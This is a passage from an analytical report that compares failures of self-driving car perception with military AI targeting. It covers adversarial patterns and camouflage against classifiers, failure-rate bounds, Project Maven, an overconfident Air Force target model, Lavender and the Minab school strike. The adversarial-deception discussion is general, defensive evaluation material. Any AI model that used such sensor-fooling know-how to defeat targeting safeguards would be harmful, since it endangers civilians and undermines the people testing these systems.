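These faults may occur because classifiers use patterns that predict the right label but that people cannot see. An attacker can alter those patterns without visibly changing the object. Developers can train a network to ignore them, but Williams and Yampolskiy report that the network then becomes less accurate on ordinary images. A weapons developer may have to accept more everyday errors to make a system harder to deceive.

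An attack can also succeed without causing a mistaken shot. Afina and Mannsperger note that attackers may aim to make commanders doubt the software and hesitate. They also describe how one false detection could enter an intelligence assessment and spread through allied networks before anyone noticed.

### What a million successful encounters can show

Road experience can limit how often software fails, provided that the future resembles the past. Suppose that a car's software has met a million trucks and recognized all of them. If it has a probability p of failing at each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is

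(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that would give such a clean record only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For a million encounters, the upper bound is about 3 failures per million. If the next 10,000 trucks are like the earlier ones, we would expect at most 0.03 failures among them.

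Even on these terms, measuring the rate of rare events requires a great deal of driving. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than theirs. Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which estimated that demonstrating safety would take tens of millions to hundreds of billions of miles.

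The encounters must also be independent. A car that passes the same 1,000 parked trucks every day for 1,000 days has a million encounters but has seen only 1,000 trucks. If failure depends on the truck's shape, the bound is closer to 3 in 1,000 than 3 in a million.

An opponent violates the other condition, that future encounters be drawn in the same way as past ones. For example, the software might fail on every truck with a certain pattern on its roof, which one truck in 10 million happens to have. A million random encounters would have a 90% chance of including none of these trucks. The bound of 3 per million would be correct for those roads, where the true failure rate is one in 10 million. But an opponent who discovers the pattern can paint it on every truck, making the software fail every time.

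The table shows how much we can learn about particular situations in a record of a million encounters without a failure. It uses the exact formula because the approximation 3/n is inaccurate when n is very small.

| Share of past encounters in this situation | Encounters, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate in this situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3% |
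| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 95% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

If fog was present in 1 in 10,000 past encounters, the software probably fails at most 3% of the time against an enemy who can only wait for fog. That limit does not apply if the enemy can create a situation that never occurred on the road. Moving a system to a new country also changes how often it meets each situation, and can make the old bound too low. But unlike the local weather, an enemy can search for the worst case and try something else after developers have corrected a fault.

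These results don't mean that the true failure rate is 100%. The enemy has to find a weakness, and a pattern that works in a photograph may fail from another angle or in the rain. But evidence that a weapon resists such tricks has to come from people trying to fool it rather than from miles driven. If a team spends a month without fooling the weapon, that result is hard to turn into a failure rate, because the 3/n rule does not apply to an enemy who has a year and a captured copy.

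### Data from roads and data from wars

Robotaxi companies can choose where their cars go, map the streets in advance and collect new images there every day. *A New Take on Modeling Simulation for Improved Autonomy*, from the US Defense Department information center DSIAC, contrasts vehicles confined to a set area with military systems, which face many more unknowns and an adversary that developers often cannot model. For example, a drone moved from a dense city to a coast would see very different surroundings.

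*Known Unknowns* (UNIDIR, 2021), a study by Arthur Holland Michel, explains that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its developers used to build and test it, and that war makes all of this difficult. It concludes that such systems will inevitably fail in ways that no one can anticipate. The study calls these failures "known unknowns" because people know that they will happen but not what they will be.

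Alcorn and colleagues found thousands of failures by searching for them, so "impossible to anticipate" is too strong for many individual failures. An example in Popular Science shows why the search matters. If testers discover that a camera confuses trees with civilians, soldiers can look out for that mistake. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for a group of people, and this never happened in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the result. Developers still cannot show that their list of failures is complete.

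Armed forces often have plenty of data but little that developers can use. Deng writes that the main shortage is of good labeled data, partly because most drones fly missions rather than collect training images. Images of vehicles taken from high above may be almost useless for a drone that approaches close to the ground. Deng cites a 2020 survey of US defense personnel in which only 13% of those on active duty and 32% of civilians said their agency had the means to label data effectively. The survey recorded only opinions, but defense departments in Australia, Britain and Canada have reported similar problems.

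Cummings points out that developers may have to collect a large new dataset for each new lidar, and again when that lidar is used in new conditions. An army that replaced a daylight camera with an infrared one would face the same problem. The enemy's equipment also changes, and there may be no images of a new vehicle until it appears at the front. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence RASAI Capability*, the Australian Army Research Centre concludes that training data in defense rarely represent the conditions of use, and that models therefore need regular updates.

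Ukraine is an important exception to the shortage of labeled images. Grosswald's *Britain Gains Access to Ukraine's Battlefield-AI Corpus* reports that the Ukrainian defense ministry has five million annotated battlefield images, drawn largely from its battle-management system and from cameras and sensors at the front. Inception-v3 was trained on about a quarter as many. No outsider has audited the ministry's account, but if it is roughly right, a country that has been at war for years can build a collection comparable to large civilian ones.

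These images may not be representative, however many there are. They come from one war, with its own landscape and vehicles, and they probably include too few well-hidden targets, because people can label only what they notice. A network could score highly on this collection and still miss the tanks that its labelers missed. Road images have a milder version of this problem, since pedestrians do not usually try to hide.

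Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic data, which are computer-generated images or measurements. Deng's example is a program meant to find people stranded on roofs in a flood, a scene for which few photographs exist. Synthetic images come with labels, and developers can vary the light or the angle. But simulators do not fully reproduce real-world physics, and they include only the enemy tricks their makers thought of.

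Real use is then the only full test. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. Uber also tested unfinished software on a public street, but it could stop testing the day after the crash in Tempe. An army that depends on a weapon during a war is much less free to withdraw it.

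### Whether deception rules out the comparison

One argument for relying on the air-defense accidents rather than the road record is that nobody on the road is trying to fool the car. This argument has some merit. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found malicious intent in eight. Only one, a case of spoofed biometrics, closely resembles an attack on a weapon's sensors. These incidents include too few attacks to show how often attacks succeed.

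The objection applies equally to the air-defense accidents. The Vincennes and Patriot crews shot down aircraft that were not trying to deceive them, so those accidents provide no evidence about how well a classifier resists deception.

Cars have an advantage as evidence because researchers have deliberately tried to make learned perception fail, as an enemy would, in experiments with road signs and lidar. These experiments are still imperfect evidence about weapons. A stop sign has a standard shape and color and stays in one place, so a car with a detailed map could notice that an expected sign was missing, whereas a drone has no map of where the enemy's tanks should be. The experiments show that physical changes to an object can fool a network, but not how often camouflage would defeat a particular weapon.

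A weapon can also fail when no one is trying to deceive it. Popular Science describes a presentation in October 2020 in which an executive of a military sensor company showed an algorithm that was supposed to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets. This was a single demonstration, and the program may have improved since, but the scene was ordinary and included no opponent. The record of self-driving cars remains relevant to failures like this one, however well an enemy can deceive a weapon.

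### Road failures as a minimum

Networks in self-driving cars make mistakes even on mapped streets, with millions of labeled images and nobody trying to fool them. We can conclude from this that similar networks should have at least as much trouble in a war, but only if several things are true of the weapon.

A car's failures suggest that a weapon would fail too only if the weapon's task is at least as hard as the car's and its sensors are no better suited to the job. A car has to deal with everything on the street, while a weapon may need to recognize only a few types of target and can ignore the rest. A missile looking for a large warship on an open sea has an easier task than a car in San Francisco. A weapon's sensors may also suit its task better, since a heat-sensing camera may find a warm engine on a night when an ordinary camera would show nothing.

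The failure on the road must also come from perception. Much of what went wrong in Tempe came from rules that discarded the pedestrian's movement history, and a weapons developer can write different rules. A comparison also cannot use false alarms alone, because a weapon with a higher threshold would have fewer of them even if its network were no better. The minimum would have to apply to how well the network separates targets from everything else.

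The last assumption is that the enemy's efforts make recognition harder overall. This is usually safe, since camouflage increases misses and decoys increase false alarms. But armies also paint their vehicles alike and move them in columns, which can make them easier to recognize than the varied cars on a street.

These assumptions are reasonable for a drone that uses an ordinary camera to find military vehicles on roads that civilians also use. Its developers should expect at least the kinds of perception failure that cars have had, such as labels that keep changing and objects lost when something blocks the view. They can't assume the same failure rates, because the drone will meet each situation more or less often than a car does. The assumptions are doubtful for the missile at sea, and they hardly apply to a classifier that sorts radar tracks, because it uses different data from a car's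 and works in different surroundings. Even after correcting every failure known from the roads, the drone's developers would still have to hire people to try to fool the drone.

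## Reports of machine learning in military targeting

The case for learning about weapons from cars depends partly on the lack of better evidence. Cummings turned to road crashes because armed forces do not share data on how their AI performs in battle. But in recent years officers, intelligence staff and drone makers have described machine learning in military targeting, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. If weapons developers could learn from these accounts how classifiers fail in war, they would need evidence from cars much less.

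These accounts deserve different amounts of trust. An officer who speaks under his own name risks embarrassment if he is wrong, but he often has a program to defend. Anonymous witnesses can be more candid, but outsiders cannot judge how much they could have seen. Developers know their products well, but they also want to sell them. Officials who leak the findings of an investigation may have seen evidence that no reporter could get, but they choose which findings to leak.

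### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with machine learning. The name now also covers the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines many kinds of military data on one map. The two are easy to confuse, but the platform can pass on errors that did not come from an image classifier.

Much of the public history of Maven comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about it. In the Texas Public Radio interview *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), she says the project began with models that had learned to recognize wedding cakes and bridal veils. Early on, they mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus.

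Operators in Somalia soon stopped using the software, partly because its markers flickered. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software examined each frame of video separately and might detect an object in one frame but not in the next. If a detector found a person in 60% of frames, the video ran at 30 frames per second, and the frames were independent, the marker would appear or vanish about 14 times a second. Software that combined five frames would miss the person in all five only 1% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because a bush that hides someone in one frame usually hides him in the next. The software in Uber's car had a related problem with changing labels and acted on them, whereas in Somalia the flicker mainly annoyed the analysts.

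*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Yet during one live raid, the software detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. On another occasion, it detected a farmer whom American forces were about to hit, and they called off the strike. People watching the same scene took about 40 seconds to notice him. Software that is usually wrong can still help if someone checks each detection against the video, but it would be very dangerous if it controlled a weapon directly. Kraus also raises the possibility that Manson's sources gave her a curated view of the project, which could mean she heard more about its successes than its failures.

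The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Citing those data, Military Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The Pentagon probably reported the figures honestly, since it had little reason to invent numbers that made its own software look bad. But they omit much of what an engineer would want to know, including how often Maven marks the wrong objects. Two detectors could each identify 60 of 100 tanks, while one also marked five trucks as tanks and the other marked 500. Military Times also gives no figure for analysts in bad weather, so it is unclear whether snow or fog reduced the software's accuracy more than the analysts'.

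Maven could be useful to an army with more images than its analysts can check, even if it finds only 60% of the tanks. Analysts find 84% of the tanks in the images they look at, so if they have time for only one image in ten, they will find about 8% of the tanks in the whole collection. Software that processes every image would find 60%.

No newer accuracy figure for Maven seems to be public. Officials have mostly reported how fast it is and how many people use it. In 2025 Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image analysis, said that 20 people using Maven had matched a targeting cell of 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Breaking Defense (2025). MeriTalk reports that Maven had more than 20,000 active users and that the agency had accredited two models under new criteria that include accuracy, so test results probably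 exist inside the agency. In 2021 an Army colonel said that AI had cut the time for a targeting decision in a simulated fight from as long as five hours to one hour while improving accuracy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

All these officials were promoting their own programs. But if Whitworth's comparison is roughly right, each of the 20 people is responsible for 100 times as many targets as their predecessors were.

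Maven also provides direct evidence of distribution shift in war. Manson says in a podcast interview with the analyst Jon Bateman that the models were not adapted to snow or to tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 (Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). American staff gathered more satellite images and had the models retrained overnight. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of her book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30% rate in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. That review circulates as an unsigned repost, so its numbers are weaker evidence than the Pentagon's. Still, the pattern resembles the hypothetical example from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, in which a model trained in forests failed in a desert. The Ukrainian case also shows that an army can sometimes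 respond within days, although nobody has published how accurate the retrained models were.

### A test of an Air Force model

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Developers had first given it data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its stated confidence was 90%, according to Defense One's article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

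If every detection in the test had a score of 0.9, a weapon with a decision threshold of 0.85 would have attacked all of them and been wrong three times out of four. Neither Simpson nor the article gives the individual scores, so the scores may have varied.

Simpson spoke on the record about an embarrassing result, so it is credible that the test went roughly as he described. His explanation, that the training data was to blame, is less certain because the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, and he did not separate their effects. Civilian experiments with rotated objects by Alcorn and colleagues suggest that the new angle alone could have caused the poor result.

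Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", which suggests combat or at least a field trial, but Defense One describes only a test with data from a different sensor. Quoting the figure as a measure of how AI performs on the battlefield goes beyond what Simpson claimed.

Defense One also reports that developers can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every angle, whereas pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are hard to get. A car company that found this fault could take more photographs, but the Air Force may have to rely on computer-generated images.

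### Lavender

On April 3, 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published an account of Israel's Lavender, which Fortune (2024) described as a system for identifying people to assassinate. The evidence came from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The dispute over Lavender is mainly about how software and people used intelligence records, and has little to do with images.

According to an account quoted by Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without checking why the software had chosen someone or examining the raw data. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, to make sure the person was male. The officers knew that Lavender was wrong about roughly 10% of the people it marked. Nover, citing the Guardian, reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that Lavender marked 37,000 people. At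 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

The 10% error rate comes from the intelligence unit's own check. According to Ynetnews, sources said the unit tested a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that 90% were right. Random sampling is a sound method, but the result depends on how the unit established who really belonged to an armed group. If it relied on the same intelligence that Lavender had used, it would have counted some of Lavender's mistakes as correct.

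If the 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them should not have been on the list. Checking that a target was male would have removed only women, not men wrongly listed because of a common name or a loose connection to a militant.

The Israeli military rejected this description in its reply to the Guardian. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and called the system "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

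Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts, which conflict directly over whether software rated people. They conflict less over human review than they seem to. The military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did, so the accounts could both be true if busy officers ignored the directives. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully verify such reports without access to the military's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel uses in Gaza and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

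The testimony is good evidence that at least some officers approved targets with almost no review, but much weaker evidence about how Lavender performed as a classifier. No public record traces even one wrongly marked person from the input data to the score, so a developer cannot tell what kind of person the software tended to misclassify, or why.

### The Minab school strike

The deadliest known targeting error involving an AI platform occurred on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, when two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The error apparently did not begin with AI. The missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).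 Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, puts the death toll at 168 or more.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it had separate entrances and walls dividing it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website, but the main American intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in another system, which was not connected to that database.

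Before the war, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System as a potential target, misclassified as military, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg's findings, reports that people then reviewed the site at several stages and that confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout. US Central Command conducted the attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

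| Link | What officials and reporters describe at Minab |
|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites had photographed the walls and play area by 2018 |
| Classification | A database entry listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility |
| Tracking | An analyst's 2019 note about the changes never reached the main database |
| Decision rule | Planners used Maven to turn possible targets into a list for the first day |
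| Human supervision | Several reviewers passed the site, and some staff expected Maven to catch outdated records |
| Organization | Leaders shortened the planning and cut the civilian-harm staff |

Tracking a building means keeping its record up to date. The American database kept one label for years after the site had changed. Uber's software had the opposite fault: it changed the pedestrian's label so often that it lost her history.

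On present reporting, the central error was a stale database entry, and nobody has described a classifier misreading an image of the school. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. But imagery from 2019 should have shown walls that were complete by 2017. The image may have been older or less clear than the commercial ones, or someone may have looked at the school and failed to recognize it.

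Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. The officials and Palantir could both be right. Tesla had likewise not designed its emergency braking for crossing trucks, but a driver who had never seen it fail might have expected it to work. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target for signs that the target should be ruled out. One person familiar with the work said the feature had already found anomalies. Its addition shows that such a check was feasible, but does not show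 that Palantir had promised one.

CNN's sources give a different explanation. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons’ Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn* relays CNN's reporting that senior commanders, for "expediency", bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. If that is true, trust in Maven explains less of the failure, because people overrode a warning. Both explanations may be right, since planners may have trusted the software while commanders in the same headquarters were in a hurry.

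How much AI contributed is also disputed. According to Military Times, former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame. Military Times also reports that Maven used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. Manson says that the language models speed up decisions and do not find targets in images. No public account shows what any model did with the Minab entry. Central Command's commander has said that people make the final decision on what to hit, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because people approved the strike whatever AI's role was.

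Many articles about Minab, including reports in The New Indian Express and the Hindustan Times, repeat Bloomberg's findings without independent confirmation, so the evidence is narrower than the number of articles suggests. The claim that the intelligence was outdated has the best support, because CNN, The New York Times and analyses of satellite images all point to it. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven comes mainly from anonymous officials cited by Bloomberg. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and Pentagon officials plan to hold back the internal report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold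 report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

Faster strikes would have made outdated records more dangerous even if Maven had added no errors of its own. If one entry in 500 wrongly lists a civilian building as military, a force that strikes 50 targets a day will hit such a building about once every ten days, and it can correct its records after the first mistake. At 1,000 targets in a day, it will hit about two such buildings before anyone has time to correct the records.

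### Drones in Ukraine

Drones that recognize targets themselves are closer to the weapon most people in this debate have in mind, but less evidence about them is available. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Lancet and Geran-2 as deployed but give no accuracy figures. For Russian drones, the public evidence is little more than reports that the capability exists.

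Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in a large offensive, where vehicles are in the open. His remark is credible because a company director has little commercial reason to understate what his product can do. However, it is an estimate from an interview, and he describes no test behind it. He also does not say how often the software mistakenly locks on to a civilian car or a destroyed tank.

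His remark suggests that soldiers trying to survive used ordinary battlefield camouflage to hide more than half of the targets from software in actual use. Laboratory experiments on deception could not have shown this. The road record of self-driving cars would not have shown it either, since pedestrians and trucks do not hide from cars.

Matviyuk also said that an operator always orders the final strike, to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said the same. Soldiers at the front may use the drones differently than the developers describe. The Ukrainian modules that Wood and colleagues describe can finish an attack after jamming has cut the radio link. An operator who confirms a tank and then loses the link has approved only what was on the screen at that moment, and can no longer call off the attack.

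Manson told Bateman that the United States has not succeeded so far in putting target recognition on drones. Developers adapted Maven's models to run on drones and trained them on images of Chinese warships, and the models sometimes recognized destroyers. But the software arrived late and was hard to fit to many different drones. The disappointing results therefore come partly from problems of engineering and organization, and they are poor evidence of how well the networks recognize targets.

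In one accident she describes, an unmanned boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode while another boat was towing it out to sea during a test. The unmanned boat turned and knocked the other boat's captain into the water. The accident did not involve recognition, and it resembles Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, in which an officer gave an order without realizing that his batteries were in automatic mode.

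### Where the road cases are still needed

The reports differ most in how closely they describe the classifier.

| Report | Main source | Link it is best evidence for | What is public about the classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven accuracy, 2024 | Pentagon data, at second hand | Classification | Overall rates, and a lower rate in bad conditions |
| Air Force test, 2021 | A named general | Classification | The sensor, viewing angle and number of missiles changed |
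| Lavender, 2024 | Anonymous officers, whom the military contradicts | Human supervision | An overall error rate, without cases |
| Minab, 2026 | Anonymous officials, on an unreleased investigation | Human supervision and organization | No classifier error reported |
| Ukrainian drones | A named developer | Sensing and classification | Camouflage causes misses |

Military cases can now provide much of the evidence about human supervision that the Tesla crashes provided. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name, or a reviewer who receives a site already labeled as a naval base, is like a weapon's operator who sees only a label, whereas a Tesla driver can look at the road. Kraus also quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." The workload may encourage such haste. On one record day, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 possible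 targets to the Ukrainians with Maven's help. The Tesla evidence is still better measured, since the cars logged to a tenth of a second when they detected a driver's hands, while the 20-second figure is one officer's recollection.

The military reports cannot replace the road cases as evidence about classification and tracking, because none is specific enough to show developers which fault to check for. An engineer who learns that Maven was right 60% of the time does not know whether it missed the other objects, mislabeled them or lost them between frames, and each fault needs a different correction. The NTSB's account of the Tempe crash, by contrast, identified a flaw that developers can look for in a weapon's tracker.

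The Minab case suggests a test of the whole targeting chain that the record of self-driving car failures would not. Testers could give the system a site that has changed from a barracks to a clinic but is still labeled a barracks, along with one recent image that shows the change. They would then record how many reviewers, and which parts of the software, detected the change before the site reached the target list.

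## Why road failures are better documented, and how that biases the evidence

The public knows more about how Uber's software failed in Tempe than about any failure of a military classifier. This difference is weak evidence of how often cars and weapons fail, because it depends mostly on who investigates, what information they can demand, and who decides whether to publish.

### Who investigates a road crash

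The NTSB is a federal agency independent of both the carmakers and NHTSA. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, but it cannot fine anyone or order a recall. American law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information. After a major crash, the NTSB opens a public docket of interview transcripts, test results and investigators' factual reports. Someone who doubts that an attentive driver could have stopped in Tempe can look up the police visibility test and redo the calculation.

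NHTSA requires manufacturers to report crashes, and it can demand further information and order a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe it to the agency within five working days, and the agency publishes the description. Recalls therefore make public some failures that hurt nobody, such as Waymo's failures with school buses.

Lawsuits add to the record because injured people can demand a company's internal documents and question its engineers under oath. A trial like the one over the Key Largo crash makes some of that evidence public. But many cases settle before trial, and the documents then usually stay private.

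Crashes on public streets are also hard to hide. Police, witnesses and reporters can reach the scene without the company's permission. In Tempe, the police released the car's dashboard video three days after the crash.

### Who investigates a weapon

In the American armed forces, a commander usually appoints an officer to investigate an accident, and the officer reports to that commander. Fogarty, who investigated the Vincennes shootdown, came from the staff of Central Command, which was responsible for American operations in the Gulf. The military then decides which parts of a report are secret, and senior officials decide when to release the rest. Congress and the Pentagon's inspector general can look into particular cases, but no outside agency routinely investigates weapons failures the way the NTSB investigates crashes.

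Lawsuits seldom make up for the thinner public record of air-defense accidents. Relatives of passengers on Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that built Aegis, but in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims, largely because American law bars suits over combat.

A recent Army inquiry shows how slowly findings about a military failure can reach the public. On March 1, 2026, the day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. The base's air defenses had missed it. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, the inquiry ended in June, but the Army did not begin briefing the families until mid-November. CBS News' *Gold Star families frustrated with Pentagon investigation into Iran drone strike* reported that the Pentagon then indicated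 it might publish the report within days. It had not done so when journalists obtained copies in early December.

The report on the Iranian drone attack in Kuwait runs to nearly 400 pages, with more than 50 completely blanked out, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). It says that neither radar nor any other defensive measure detected the drone, but offers little analysis of what the Army should improve. Its conclusion that the Army made "every effort" to prevent casualties conflicts with some of the sworn statements in the report.

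The Army's investigators looked for facts rather than wrongdoing, according to an American official cited in The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*. That is not a weakness in itself, since the NTSB does not determine legal guilt either. But the NTSB had no part in running Uber's test program, whereas the Army was judging its own preparations. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the strike and filed a whistleblower complaint, wants an outside investigation for this reason.

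Armed forces have a good reason for some secrecy. If the Army had published exactly which flight paths a Patriot classified as missiles, an enemy could have built decoys to draw its fire. Carmakers have much less to fear from people who want to fool their software. But this reason justifies hiding radar ranges and decision thresholds far more than it justifies hiding whether a battery had its communications equipment.

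### What came out, and how soon

| Case | Investigator | Time to official findings | What the investigators or their superiors released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, July 1988 | An admiral from Central Command | Under 7 weeks | A redacted report with radar data |
| Tornado, March 2003 | A Royal Air Force board | About 14 months | A six-page summary |
| F/A-18, April 2003 | US Central Command | More than 20 months | A summary |
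| Tempe, March 2018 | NTSB | 2 months for a preliminary report, 20 for the full one | Both reports and a public docket |
| Minab, February 2026 | The Pentagon | None after 9 months | No report |

The military is not always slower to publish. The Pentagon took over a year less to publish its main findings on the Vincennes than the NTSB took to complete its report on Tempe. The death toll and the errors in Crowe's first public account probably gave the Pentagon a strong incentive to hurry. In the F/A-18 case, Central Command took far longer than the Pentagon had and released much less information.

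The bigger difference is who controls what gets published. The NTSB routinely publishes its findings, whether or not they embarrass the company. The Pentagon can publish quickly when it wants to, but it can also leave things out. The Navy had said the Vincennes was in international waters, and Crowe did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the ship was inside Iranian waters when it fired.

### The unreleased Minab report

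By early December 2026, a month after the midterm elections, there was no sign that the Pentagon had released its report on the Minab school strike. The delay does not seem to come from a lack of findings. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* notes that news organizations had reported preliminary findings, including the outdated targeting information, by early March. In June the Associated Press, in a story carried by WOKV, said the Pentagon was believed to have completed the report in May but had not given it to Congress.

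That same month, President Trump told reporters that he "could have a report for you tomorrow" (Federal Times, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*, 2026). Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In October, officials told Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly complete for several months, while a Pentagon spokesman said the investigation was continuing (The Straits Times).

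Congress has tried to force the report out, but neither of the two main proposals had become law by mid-November. The House's annual defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, so officials could delay the deadline indefinitely by continuing to describe the investigation as ongoing.

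The Senate committee's bill avoids that problem by pressuring the defense secretary himself. It would limit his travel budget to 25% of the usual amount until the Pentagon hands over its investigations of Minab and of three strikes in Yemen in 2025. The armed services committees of both chambers would receive the unredacted Minab investigation and all supporting documents, according to The Washington Times (2026). Last year's defense legislation contained a similar provision, and senators are again complaining of overdue reports, so the threat may not be enough.

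Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on November 17 that the House had passed its bill 216 to 212 in July, but the Senate had not taken up its own. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass a compromise by January 3, 2027, both bills expire. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then control the committees. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has said oversight of the Pentagon will be the committee Democrats' top priority.

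Even if both provisions became law, the report would go to committees rather than the public. Representative García's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026) proposed that the Pentagon publish all its investigative reports on the strike, with secret material removed, within 30 days of the law taking effect. The Pentagon would also have to publish a summary naming the source of the data behind the decision to attack. That could help establish how an outdated record reached the target list, although the amendment does not specifically require an account of what the software did with the record.

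### How publication distorts the count

Suppose that cars and weapons each have 100 failures, and that 80 of the car failures and 5 of the weapon failures become public. An outsider who counts only the public failures might wrongly conclude that cars fail 16 times as often.

Dividing the number of known cases by the publication rate gives the total number of failures, which is 100 for both machines (80 / 0.8 and 5 / 0.05). But nobody outside the armed forces knows the rate for weapons. Five known cases could mean 10 failures if half become public, or 500 if only 1% do. Without an estimate of that rate, counts of known cases can't show which machine fails more often.

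Publication can also distort which failures seem typical, and correcting the totals does not fix this. In the following example, the overall publication rates are still 80% and 5%, but some failures are more likely to become public than others.

| Invented failures | Actual number | Share made public | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, someone hurt | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Car, nobody hurt | 50 | 60% | 30 |
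| Weapon, false alarm | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Weapon, miss | 80 | 1.25% | 1 |

Half of all the car failures hurt someone, compared with 50 of the 80 known ones, or about 63%. The distortion is much worse for weapons, where false alarms make up only 20% of all failures but four of the five known ones. A developer who relied on this record might raise the weapon's decision threshold, which would make it miss real targets even more often, although misses are already its more common failure.

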